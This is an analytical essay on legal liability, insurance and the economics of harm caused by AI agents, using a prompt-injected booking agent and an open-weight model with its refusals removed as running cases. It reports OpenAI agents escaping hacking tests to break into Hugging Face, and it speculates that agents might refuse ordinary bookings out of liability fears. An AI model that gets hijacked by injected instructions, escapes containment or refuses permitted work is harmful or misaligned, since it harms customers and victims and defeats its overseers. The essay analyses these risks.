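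AI companies generally use liability caps and indemnities to protect themselves. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's commercial terms that year limited each side's liability, with some exceptions, to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The companies' main promise to defend business customers covered intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent had been hijacked.

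Suppose the travel company had paid its developer $60,000 in fees over the past year under a cap of this kind. The customers collect $1,000,000 from the travel company, which then asks the developer for its $400,000 share. If the cap covers contribution claims, the developer pays only $60,000 and the travel company bears $940,000. If the travel company had promised to indemnify the developer against any claim arising from its booking agent, it would have to repay whatever the customers collected from the developer, and would bear the whole $1,000,000 regardless of the court's 60/40 division.

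These terms don't bind the travel company's customers, who never agreed to them. The customers could still sue the developer directly, and the developer couldn't use its cap to limit their claims. An indemnity would let the developer seek the money from the travel company afterwards, but it wouldn't reduce what the customers could claim. It would also be worth little if the travel company had gone bankrupt.

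The customers do have a contract with the travel company, and its terms of service might limit their claims. If 2,000 customers lost $500 each and the terms capped each claim at the $200 booking price, they could collect at most $400,000 of their $1 million loss from the company. Courts don't enforce every such term. British law makes unfair terms unenforceable against consumers, and many American courts refuse to apply caps to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Under the EU Directive, a company can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

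In the unleashing case, contracts do almost nothing to divide the loss or collect it. Under a typical open-weight licence, the publisher gives no warranty and accepts no liability. That may stop the extortionist from suing the developer, but it doesn't bind the clinic, which never accepted the licence. If the licence banned criminal use, the developer could sue the extortionist for breaking it, but would then compete with the clinic for his $50,000.

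Contracts are therefore better at dividing a loss between companies than at deciding whether a stranger receives compensation. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. A small travel company may be unable to negotiate these terms with a large developer. Its share of the loss would then depend more on bargaining power than on which company could have prevented the theft.

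### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay when a liable party can't, if the policy covers the loss. Most businesses have a general liability policy, which covers injuries to other people, damage to their property and certain wrongs such as defamation. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for harm arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick.

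*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of the exclusion. The first removes cover for injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. The second removes cover only for defamation and similar wrongs. The third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Each version takes effect only when an insurer adds it to a policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them.

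General liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses from stolen data, so the $1,000,000 lost by the travel company's customers would probably not have been covered even without the exclusions. The exclusions matter much more for a developer that a court holds liable for a patient's injury or the clinic's damaged scanners.

The travel company would instead claim on its cyber policy, which covers losses from computer attacks. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla AI, said cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description better than the hijacking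 does.

Even so, the travel company's insurer could dispute the claim. Many policies pay only after a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. The insurer might argue that nobody broke in, since the agent opened the card records using access the company had given it. The company would answer that the attacker had no permission to use that access. A sentence in the policy stating that prompt injection counts as unauthorised access would settle the matter, and any company that runs agents should ask for one.

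Different insurance policies may cover different parts of one incident. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report in which the insurer AXA XL identified four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud using faked media, data breaches, faulty output that harms others, and a failure at a major AI supplier. According to the report, each kind involves different policies, but it does not specify which policy would pay for which loss. If a company has several insurers, each could claim that another should pay.

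Brokers have objected to broad exclusions for that reason. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" in October (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that insurers won't be able to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has a reason to oppose exclusions, but Studer's point is sound. If a criminal uses an AI agent to find an old flaw in a clinic's software, it is unclear whether AI or the missing update caused the loss. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far, which makes the risk hard to price.

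Insurers have more reason to worry about many losses happening at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 travel companies, each with a 5% yearly chance of a $1,000,000 theft, should expect about 50 thefts a year, costing $50 million. If the thefts are independent, it will almost never face more than 75. But if all the companies use the same model and one hidden instruction works on every agent, the insurer could owe $1 billion in a week. According to Claims Journal, some insurers have discussed excluding failures of a single model or platform that affect many companies.

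Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. Fortune (2025) described a start-up, AIUC, that combines safety standards for agents, independent audits and insurance priced according to the agent's safety. In April 2026 Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, launched an American cyber policy that explicitly covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million (Cowbell, 2026). It is for organisations with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion, so a small clinic couldn't buy it. In November Cowbell added a separate liability policy for AI agents, aimed at smaller firms (Rosanes, 2026). Such a policy might suit the travel company if it covers data theft by an outsider as well as the agent's own mistakes.

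Liability insurance wouldn't pay the extortionist's share, since insurers don't cover a policyholder's deliberate crimes. The extortionist has only $50,000 and the developer may not be liable, so the clinic's own insurance would be a far more dependable source of money than a lawsuit against the developer. If the clinic had $5 million of cyber cover that included extortion and lost income, it could recover half its loss, less any deductible, without proving that anyone else was at fault. Its insurer could then take over that part of the claim and decide whether suing the developer was worth the expense.

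## Working out how each allocation changes developers' safety incentives

The clinic's insurance would pay the clinic, but it wouldn't make anyone's agent safer. Economists who study liability are mostly interested in the effect on safety. They treat compensation as moving a loss from one person to another, and look for the rule that minimizes the total of accident losses and spending on precautions.

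In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a shop could prevent $1,000 in flood damage with a $5 valve, while its neighbour would have to build a $300 wall. If the shop has to pay for the damage, it will use the valve. The court doesn't need to know about the valve, as long as it picks the party best placed to look for a cheap precaution. This makes the principle attractive for AI agents, because judges know little about how to secure them.

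### An example with two safeguards

The principle is harder to apply when two parties can each prevent part of a loss. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing outsiders a $1,000,000 loss, an expected loss of $100,000. The developer can add a safeguard that costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 5%. The deployer can add a different one that costs $10,000 and cuts it to 4%. With both, the chance falls to 1%.

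We assume for now that both companies know these figures, can pay any judgment, don't negotiate with each other and care only about their own costs.

| Rule | Who adds a safeguard | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Neither | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability on the developer alone | Developer | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Strict liability on the deployer alone | Deployer | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
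| Strict liability, split evenly | Deployer | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Negligence, with care expected of both | Both | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

If only the developer is liable, the deployer gains nothing by spending $10,000 on its safeguard, so it spends nothing. Likewise, the developer spends nothing on its own safeguard if only the deployer is liable. Calabresi's principle correctly places liability on the deployer rather than the developer, because the deployer can avoid the harm at lower cost. But putting the whole loss on either company leaves a worthwhile safeguard unused.

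An even split does no better than liability on the deployer alone. The deployer adds its safeguard whatever the developer does. The developer's safeguard would then reduce the expected loss from $40,000 to $10,000, but half of that $30,000 saving would go to the deployer, so the developer would be spending $20,000 to save $15,000.

Some other splits would work. If the developer bore 70% of the loss, its safeguard would save it $21,000 and the deployer's would save the deployer $12,000, so both would adopt their safeguards. But both do so only if the developer's share is between two-thirds and three-quarters. A jury that divides responsibility according to how badly each party behaved would choose a share in that range only by chance.

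Negligence rules avoid the problem because a careless company can owe the whole loss, while a careful one owes nothing. If the deployer is careful, a careless developer has an expected liability of $40,000, which it can avoid by spending $20,000. If the developer is careful, a careless deployer has an expected liability of $50,000, which it can avoid by spending $10,000. Both therefore add their safeguards. But victims bear the remaining 1% risk, because they recover nothing if both companies were careful.

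A mixed rule could keep the good incentives and also compensate the victims. Suppose the deployer must always pay them, but can recover the money from a careless developer. The developer adds its safeguard to avoid that claim. The deployer adds its own because it still bears the risk that remains after the developer's safeguard. The total cost is again $40,000, but the deployer, rather than the victims, bears the remaining $10,000.

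### How many risky agents companies run

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that who bears the remaining risk affects how much people engage in a risky activity, as well as who is compensated. Under negligence, courts consider whether a driver was speeding but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. A careful driver therefore has no reason to count the accidents that careful driving still causes, and may drive too much. Under strict liability, the driver pays for those accidents too, and so gives up trips that are worth less than their full cost.

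In the example, suppose the agent earns the two companies a total of $35,000 a year before any spending on safety. Under a negligence rule, they spend $30,000 on safeguards, make $5,000 and keep running it. Victims still lose $10,000 a year on average, so the agent does more harm than good. If the companies also had to pay for that loss, they would lose $5,000 a year and switch the agent off.

A developer's level of activity includes how many models it releases, how many agents it tests at once and how long it lets them run. A court could find that OpenAI should have isolated its hacking tests better, but would find it harder to decide whether the company should have run half as many. Strict liability would leave that decision to OpenAI and make it pay for any resulting harm.

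Shavell's result also implies that a strictly liable company may do too little if its agents bring large benefits to outsiders. Strict liability makes the company count the harm its agents do to outsiders, but nothing makes it count those benefits.

### Contracts, shared safeguards and mistaken courts

The two companies could improve on a bad rule by making a deal. Suppose only the deployer is liable and it has already added its safeguard. The developer's safeguard would save the deployer another $30,000 a year, so the deployer could pay the developer $25,000 to add it. Each would gain $5,000, and the total would fall to $40,000. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) is the classic source for the idea that parties who can bargain easily will reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes liable.

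Such a deal requires the deployer to know whether the safeguard works. A travel company can't easily judge a developer's claim that its new model is harder to hijack, and it won't pay extra for good safeguards if it can't tell them from bad ones. Independent testing would help. Small customers also rarely negotiate. An older version of Anthropic's customer terms left customers to judge whether the model's outputs suited their use and whether a person should review them. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, reads Anthropic's consumer terms as making users fully responsible for what Claude does when it acts for them. It adds that product liability and consumer law may limit this, particularly in the EU. Terms like these can move a loss to someone who can't prevent it.

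If one safeguard protects many deployers, almost any share of the liability would persuade the developer to add it. Suppose the $20,000 safeguard works for 1,000 careful deployers, each running an agent with the risks in the example. It would save $30 million a year in expected losses, so a developer that bore only 1% of those losses would save $300,000. Even a $5 million safeguard would be worthwhile, and the developer would build it if it bore at least a sixth of the losses. No single deployer would pay $5 million to save itself $30,000, and it would be hard to get 1,000 of them to share the bill. This is a strong reason to put some liability on developers of widely used models, even when each deployer can prevent its own losses more cheaply than the developer can.

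Courts also make mistakes about whether a developer took care. In the example of the developer with one careful deployer, suppose that victims can prove a careless developer's fault only half the time, and that courts wrongly blame a careful developer one time in five. Carelessness then costs the developer $20,000 a year, which is half of $40,000. Care costs $22,000, because the developer pays for the safeguard and for a fifth of the remaining $10,000 loss, so it would skip the safeguard. The rules on logs and disclosure therefore affect safety as well as compensation, since a developer whose faults are easy to prove has more reason to avoid them.

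Mistakes can also make companies too careful. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a company unsure how much care a court will require may spend too much on it, because a little extra care can noticeably reduce its chance of being held liable for all the harm. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether the developer was careful enough, but victims must still show whose agent caused the harm. If half of them can't, the developer bears only half of the losses.

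### Parties that can't pay

A person or company that can't pay for the harm it may cause has too little reason to take care or to avoid the dangerous activity altogether. Someone who owns $50,000 can lose no more than that, even if they are held liable for $1,000,000. Shavell named this problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

The extortionist in the unleashing case is the clearest example. An attacker whom nobody can identify is in much the same position, even if he is rich, because he doesn't expect to pay damages. Prison can deter such people only if the police have a reasonable chance of finding them.

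The same problem affects small developers. Suppose the deployer in the example is careful and the developer is strictly liable for whatever harm remains. The developer's $20,000 safeguard cuts the chance of a loss from 4% to 1%, but the developer can lose only what it has. It therefore needs about $667,000 in assets for the 3-point reduction to be worth the safeguard's cost. Under negligence, it would need only $500,000, because the safeguard would remove its whole 4% chance of having to pay. Negligence therefore works slightly better when defendants have few assets, though it doesn't help if the developer has almost nothing.

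Larger companies can create the problem deliberately by putting their riskiest work in a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, found that the number of small firms in hazardous American industries grew substantially as liability for workers' long-term illnesses increased. They interpreted the growth as an attempt to shield the parent companies' assets.

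Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that covers the full $1,000,000 would save $30,000 a year if the developer added its safeguard. If the insurer passed that saving on in a lower premium, even a poor developer would add the safeguard. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied Texas after the state required oil and gas producers to guarantee funds for environmental damage. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially. Some of them left the industry, and larger firms with better records took over most of their production.

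This remedy restores the developer's incentive to be careful only if the insurer knows what the developer does. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance removes that incentive. An insurer can inspect an oil well much more easily than it can tell how often a new model will obey hidden instructions. With so few claims to learn from, insurers would have to rely on tests and audits.

Another approach is to check agents before they cause harm. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a user, an agent provider and a website where the agent acts for the user. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the provider spends too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the website and on strangers. They propose certifying agents that meet standards such as keeping auditable records and letting users withdraw permission. Websites couldn't refuse certified agents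 merely for being automated, but could refuse uncertified ones. A provider would therefore have a reason to be careful even if it had no assets. Their simulations illustrate the argument but don't estimate how certification would affect a real market. Certification would do little about the extortionist, whose agent doesn't ask the clinic for permission.

### Losses too large for any company

Even a rich developer may be unable to pay for a very large loss. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. It wouldn't spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger completely, even though the safeguard would save society a net $80 million a year.

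In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. He also wants punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's compensation, for risks too large to insure. Courts usually reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would award them without either when a smaller accident shows that the developer had also risked a much larger one. He would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance.

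Punitive damages for minor accidents would charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe while it can still pay. In the example, $95 million of the expected loss falls on people who cannot prevent it. Suppose the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1% chance each year of causing a minor accident. If courts added $9.5 billion in punitive damages for each such accident, the developer would expect to pay another $95 million a year and would buy the $20 million safeguard.

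The proposal addresses a problem that ordinary damages can't, since no court will be able to collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe. But the award would be hard to set. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000,000, the same calculation would give $95 million instead of $9.5 billion. Experts disagree about such probabilities by more than a factor of 100, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between their estimates. The US Supreme Court also wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident caused $1 million of harm, a $9.5 billion award would be 9,500 times the compensation.

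Weil's approach also relies on a smaller accident happening first. Some dangers might give no warning, and a developer that expects a $9.5 billion bill has a strong reason to hide minor accidents. The approach therefore seems most useful alongside safety rules that apply before release, particularly for dangers that a regulator can test for directly.

The American Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear power, offers another model. Each reactor's operator buys insurance and must also contribute to a shared fund if any reactor has a serious accident. This makes roughly $16 billion available and gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. But the Act caps the industry's liability, so operators have no financial reason to consider losses above the cap.

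### What models of software and AI predict

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011), by Terrence August and Tunay Tunca, is less favourable to liability than the simple example is. They compared making a software seller pay for users' losses, making the seller pay users' costs of installing security updates, and imposing security standards. In their model, users decide whether to buy the software and whether to update it, and those who don't update put others at risk as well as themselves.

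In the short run, when the seller can't change how secure its software is, making it pay for losses didn't improve overall welfare. Users who expect compensation have less reason to install updates. In the long run, when the seller can invest in security, liability for losses could increase both that investment and overall welfare, but only if attackers rarely struck before an update was available.

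Hijacking an agent looks more like the unfavourable case, because attackers keep inventing new wording and no update fully fixes the weakness. But other parts of August and Tunca's model fit agents badly. The developer of a hosted AI model can update it for everyone, so customers' failure to install updates matters much less. And the people who lose money in August and Tunca's model are the software's own users, whereas a hijacked booking agent harms the travel company's customers, outsiders who can't choose or update the AI model, which makes liability more important.

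*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies minimum safety standards instead of damages. The developer of a general-purpose model first chooses how much safety to build in, and a company that adapts the model can then add more. Each pays for the safety it contributes, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The two share revenue, which increases with the final level of safety.

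In their model, a weak standard on the adapting company alone can make the product less safe. In the simplest setting, with all costs and revenue on the same scale and revenue split evenly, each company contributes 0.25 to safety without regulation, for a total of 0.50. If the law requires the adapter to bring the total to at least 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, because the adapter still earns slightly more by supplying the whole 0.49 than by giving up. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the adapter's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

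Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of the simple model where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak standard has this effect. The range of harmful standards is wider when the developer receives a larger share of the revenue. The effect disappears if the standard is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without it. Setting standards for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each is willing to invest more because the law stops the other from cutting back.

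This result is a reason not to make only deployers responsible for a modest level of care, since developers might respond by leaving the safety work to them. It doesn't apply directly to liability, because the model includes strict penalties for missing a standard but not victims' losses, and it assumes that customers pay more for safer products. A developer that might owe damages would have a reason to keep investing in safety that the model leaves out.

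### Evidence from other industries

Nobody seems to have measured whether liability makes AI developers spend more on safety, and courts have issued too few judgments against developers for a good study. Evidence from other industries shows that liability often changes behaviour, though not always as its designers intended.

The closest comparison may be American payment cards. In October 2015, card networks shifted the cost of much counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side of a transaction, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chip technology. Visa, which had promoted the change, later reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at shops that had upgraded. Criminals moved much of their fraud online, where chips don't help, but the rule did get shops to buy equipment that many had put off buying for years. It worked partly because everyone could tell whether a shop had a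 chip reader, and no safeguard against prompt injection is that easy to check.

Evidence from childbirth suggests that safety depends on who pays for harm as well as how much they pay. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001. Complications fell when states limited joint and several liability, so that a doctor's share of a judgment depended more on the doctor's own fault, and rose when states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. Joint and several liability may compensate victims more reliably, but if a rich hospital or developer ends up paying everyone's share, the others have less reason to be careful.

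Evidence from small aircraft suggests that liability rules also affect how careful users are. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that the chance of an accident then fell by about 14%. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and took more precautions. However, removing the developer's liability might not make deployers nearly as careful, because a careless pilot risks his own life, whereas a careless deployer mostly risks its customers' money.

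The evidence on suppliers is more worrying for developers of general-purpose models. In the late 1980s, a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, many of which failed. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon for a tiny fraction of each implant's price. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) found a large drop in new implant patents but no significant drop in patents on the materials.

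DuPont's position resembles that of a developer whose model runs inside a small, insolvent company's agent. A supplier that earns little from a risky use and may have to pay for all the harm it causes will probably stop serving that use. That may make sense if the use is extortion, but much less if it is medical care. Unlike DuPont, a developer can often make the model itself safer, or block a customer who misuses it, without abandoning a whole industry.

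Moderate liability can also encourage innovation, because companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to invent safer products. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that higher liability costs went with more research spending across most of the range they studied, and with less only when costs were very high.

### What Anthropic told investors

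In a securities filing made public in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares, Anthropic lists among its own risks the possibility that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks among the filing's 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

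A month earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) had reported from the prospectus that customers and users might bring claims over agents' actions. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that Anthropic warned its contractual liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for such claims. The company also said the law hasn't settled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else, or when they bind the person or organisation that deployed it. An agent with deep access to a customer's systems might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse.

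Contracts may also increase what Anthropic owes. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has given some indemnities with no upper limit, and that its insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), the filing warns that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Weil's punitive damages are meant for harm that insurance can't cover.

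Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers take agent liability seriously, but weak evidence that liability has changed how the company builds agents. Uncertain liability can also weaken deterrence, because a company that can't tell whether a safeguard will reduce what it owes has less reason to pay for it.

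EconoTimes also notes Anthropic's warning that delaying, restricting or withholding a model for further testing could hurt its competitive position. Liability could reduce this disadvantage for careful developers by making rivals that release early pay for harm that testing would have prevented. The effect would be weaker against a rival with no assets in the country where the victims sue.

Government officials have so far given only general hints about who will pay. The Free Press Journal reports that US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that responsibility lies with the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should answer for an unforeseen result. Making that user pay would do little to prevent harm, because someone who couldn't have foreseen the harm could have avoided it only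 by not using the agent at all.

### Side effects

Liability can make companies less open. In its suit against OpenAI, California relies partly on the company's own count of how often it lost control of its agents. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer not to keep such a count. Negligence liability strengthens that incentive, since what a company knew is evidence against it. Strict liability makes that knowledge less important, although a company still benefits if victims never learn whose agent harmed them. Under American evidence rules, a victim generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, but the rules don't similarly protect a frank report of what went wrong.

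*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. Lawmakers could give developers immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, or set up a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. Haykel wants more work on combining these with liability. Immunity would encourage openness, but a developer that had passed its audit would have no further financial reason to improve. A fund would help victims quickly, but would not deter anyone unless riskier companies paid more into it. It seems better to protect reporting, for example by keeping prompt incident reports out of court, while leaving the developer liable for the harm.

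Open-weight releases are especially sensitive to liability because a developer that gives a model away can't raise its price to cover the risk. Suppose a release would bring users $30 million in benefits, earn the developer $2 million and cause $5 million in expected harm. Society would gain $27 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $3 million and so keep the weights private. If the expected harm were $50 million, it would be right to withhold the model, but a negligence rule might not lead the developer to do so if courts were reluctant to call publication careless. The case for strict liability on open-weight developers therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the model is.

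Developers might also make agents less useful. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, found that when states limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9% without any substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the earlier care had evidently protected doctors more than patients. A developer worried about lawsuits might similarly have its agent ask for approval before every step, refuse ordinary bookings or show warnings that users ignore. These measures would look good in court but might prevent few thefts. Courts could discourage them by asking developers for evidence that their safeguards work.

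Heavy liability may also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and insurance over more customers. In Texas, most of the production that small companies gave up went to larger ones with better environmental records, so concentration there came with less pollution. In AI, though, relying on fewer models would increase the risk of the simultaneous hijackings that worry insurers. Exempting small developers would protect competition, but it would remove liability from companies that already have the least reason to be careful because they can't pay much. Helping them pay for testing and insurance would weaken their incentives less.

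## Comparing the liability laws now proposed

American courts may take years to decide who pays when an agent causes harm, and several members of Congress want to settle that by statute. The Trump administration would mostly leave it to lawsuits under existing law. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing laws would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

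Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes strict liability, which current American law doesn't clearly impose on AI developers. Gabriel Weil warned in the same article that, under current law, an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable. He is right about the federal hacking statute, which requires intentional access. His warning is less convincing about compensation, because a careless company can still owe damages for negligence. But a victim who can't prove carelessness, or whose loss is purely financial, may well be owed nothing.

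A Senate subcommittee discussed this problem on 30 September 2026. Its chair, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that agents are products, and that anyone who makes one recklessly should be held responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Most other Republicans on the panel were more worried about competition with China.

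Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already apply to AI companies, but that the need to prove intent could limit the hacking laws. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. A patient hurt in the attack on the clinic would then not have to prove carelessness, but strict liability would not help the clinic itself or the travel company's customers.

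The table shows how the main American proposals would apply to the two running cases. "Outsider" here means a victim who has no contract with the defendant.

| Proposal | Who pays in the hijacking case | Who pays in the unleashing case | Main defences left | Can an outsider sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Probably nobody who isn't already liable | The extortionist, and the developer if its safeguards were unreasonable | Reasonable safeguards; for operators, lack of knowledge | Probably, for losses like the clinic's |
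| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | The developer if its model was defective, and perhaps the travel company | The extortionist, and the developer if its model was defective | No defect; no safer design; a change nobody could anticipate | Individuals can, but companies probably can't |
| CLAIM Act, a draft (Trahan) | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Reasonable care is no defence | Yes |
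| ARCH Act, a model bill (Future of Life Institute) | Nobody, because the loss is too small | Nobody, for the same reason | Harm below the threshold; unforeseeable harm from open weights | Yes, after a catastrophe |
| RISE Act (Lummis) | No change | No change | Immunity for some professional uses | As under existing law |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No change | No change | Protection from some claims over very large harms | As under existing law |

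None of the federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Dick Durbin and Cynthia Lummis, the lead sponsors of the AI LEAD and RISE Acts, are leaving the Senate at the same time, so another member of Congress would have to reintroduce their bills.

### Criminal penalties for missing safeguards

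Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Reports differ on whether they formally introduced it. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote that they planned to. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, said only that the senators had announced the legislation.

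The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes its main terms. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or losses by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

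"Should have known" is a negligence standard, but Roll Call reported before the announcement that the bill would punish reckless design. Recklessness requires knowing about the risk, and the difference matters a great deal because Murphy has said that executives might go to prison. American law seldom punishes executives for failing to prevent something, but in *United States v. Park* (1975), a supermarket chain's president was convicted and given a small fine over rats in a warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem.

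Leading models can now find and exploit software flaws, so hardly any large developer could deny that it should have known. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The break-in at Hugging Face closely matches the kind of case the bill covers, since OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they got out. But the bill's criminal provisions couldn't apply to it, because the Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after they acted.

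The clinic would gain more from this bill than the travel company's customers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines loss mainly as the cost of responding to an attack and restoring data, plus revenue lost while a service is down. Much of the clinic's $10 million fits that definition, but money stolen with card details doesn't obviously fit. The booking agent also needed no hacking ability to send out records it already had permission to open.

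In the unleashing case, the bill adds little to the extortionist's existing liability. The developer would be liable if a jury decided that refusals anyone can remove are not a reasonable safeguard for a model that can hack into a clinic. The jury would probably want to know whether the developer had tested the model without its refusals before publishing it.

The existing Act could still defeat the clinic's suit. It lets people who suffer damage or loss sue the violator, but one sentence bars suits for the negligent design of software. Unless Congress changes or overrides that sentence, a developer could argue that it covers poor safeguards.

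### Product liability under the AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Durbin and Hawley introduced on 29 September, would treat every AI system as a product and create a federal right to sue over it. A claimant could rely on careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The claimant could also win without proving carelessness by showing that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

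The bill would remove two of the main obstacles facing the travel company's customers. The model's developer could no longer argue that it supplied a service, and the economic loss rule wouldn't block the claim, because the bill counts financial injury as harm. To prove careless design, the customers would still have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable".

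The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the accident itself, provided that defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind and that this one wasn't caused solely by something else. Unlike the traditional American rule, the bill wouldn't require the defendant to have controlled whatever caused the harm, which suits hijacking cases because nobody had sole control.

Under the bill, a deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it, and the travel company did neither. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the travel company from the case if it asks, even though the travel company's design gave the agent the card details.

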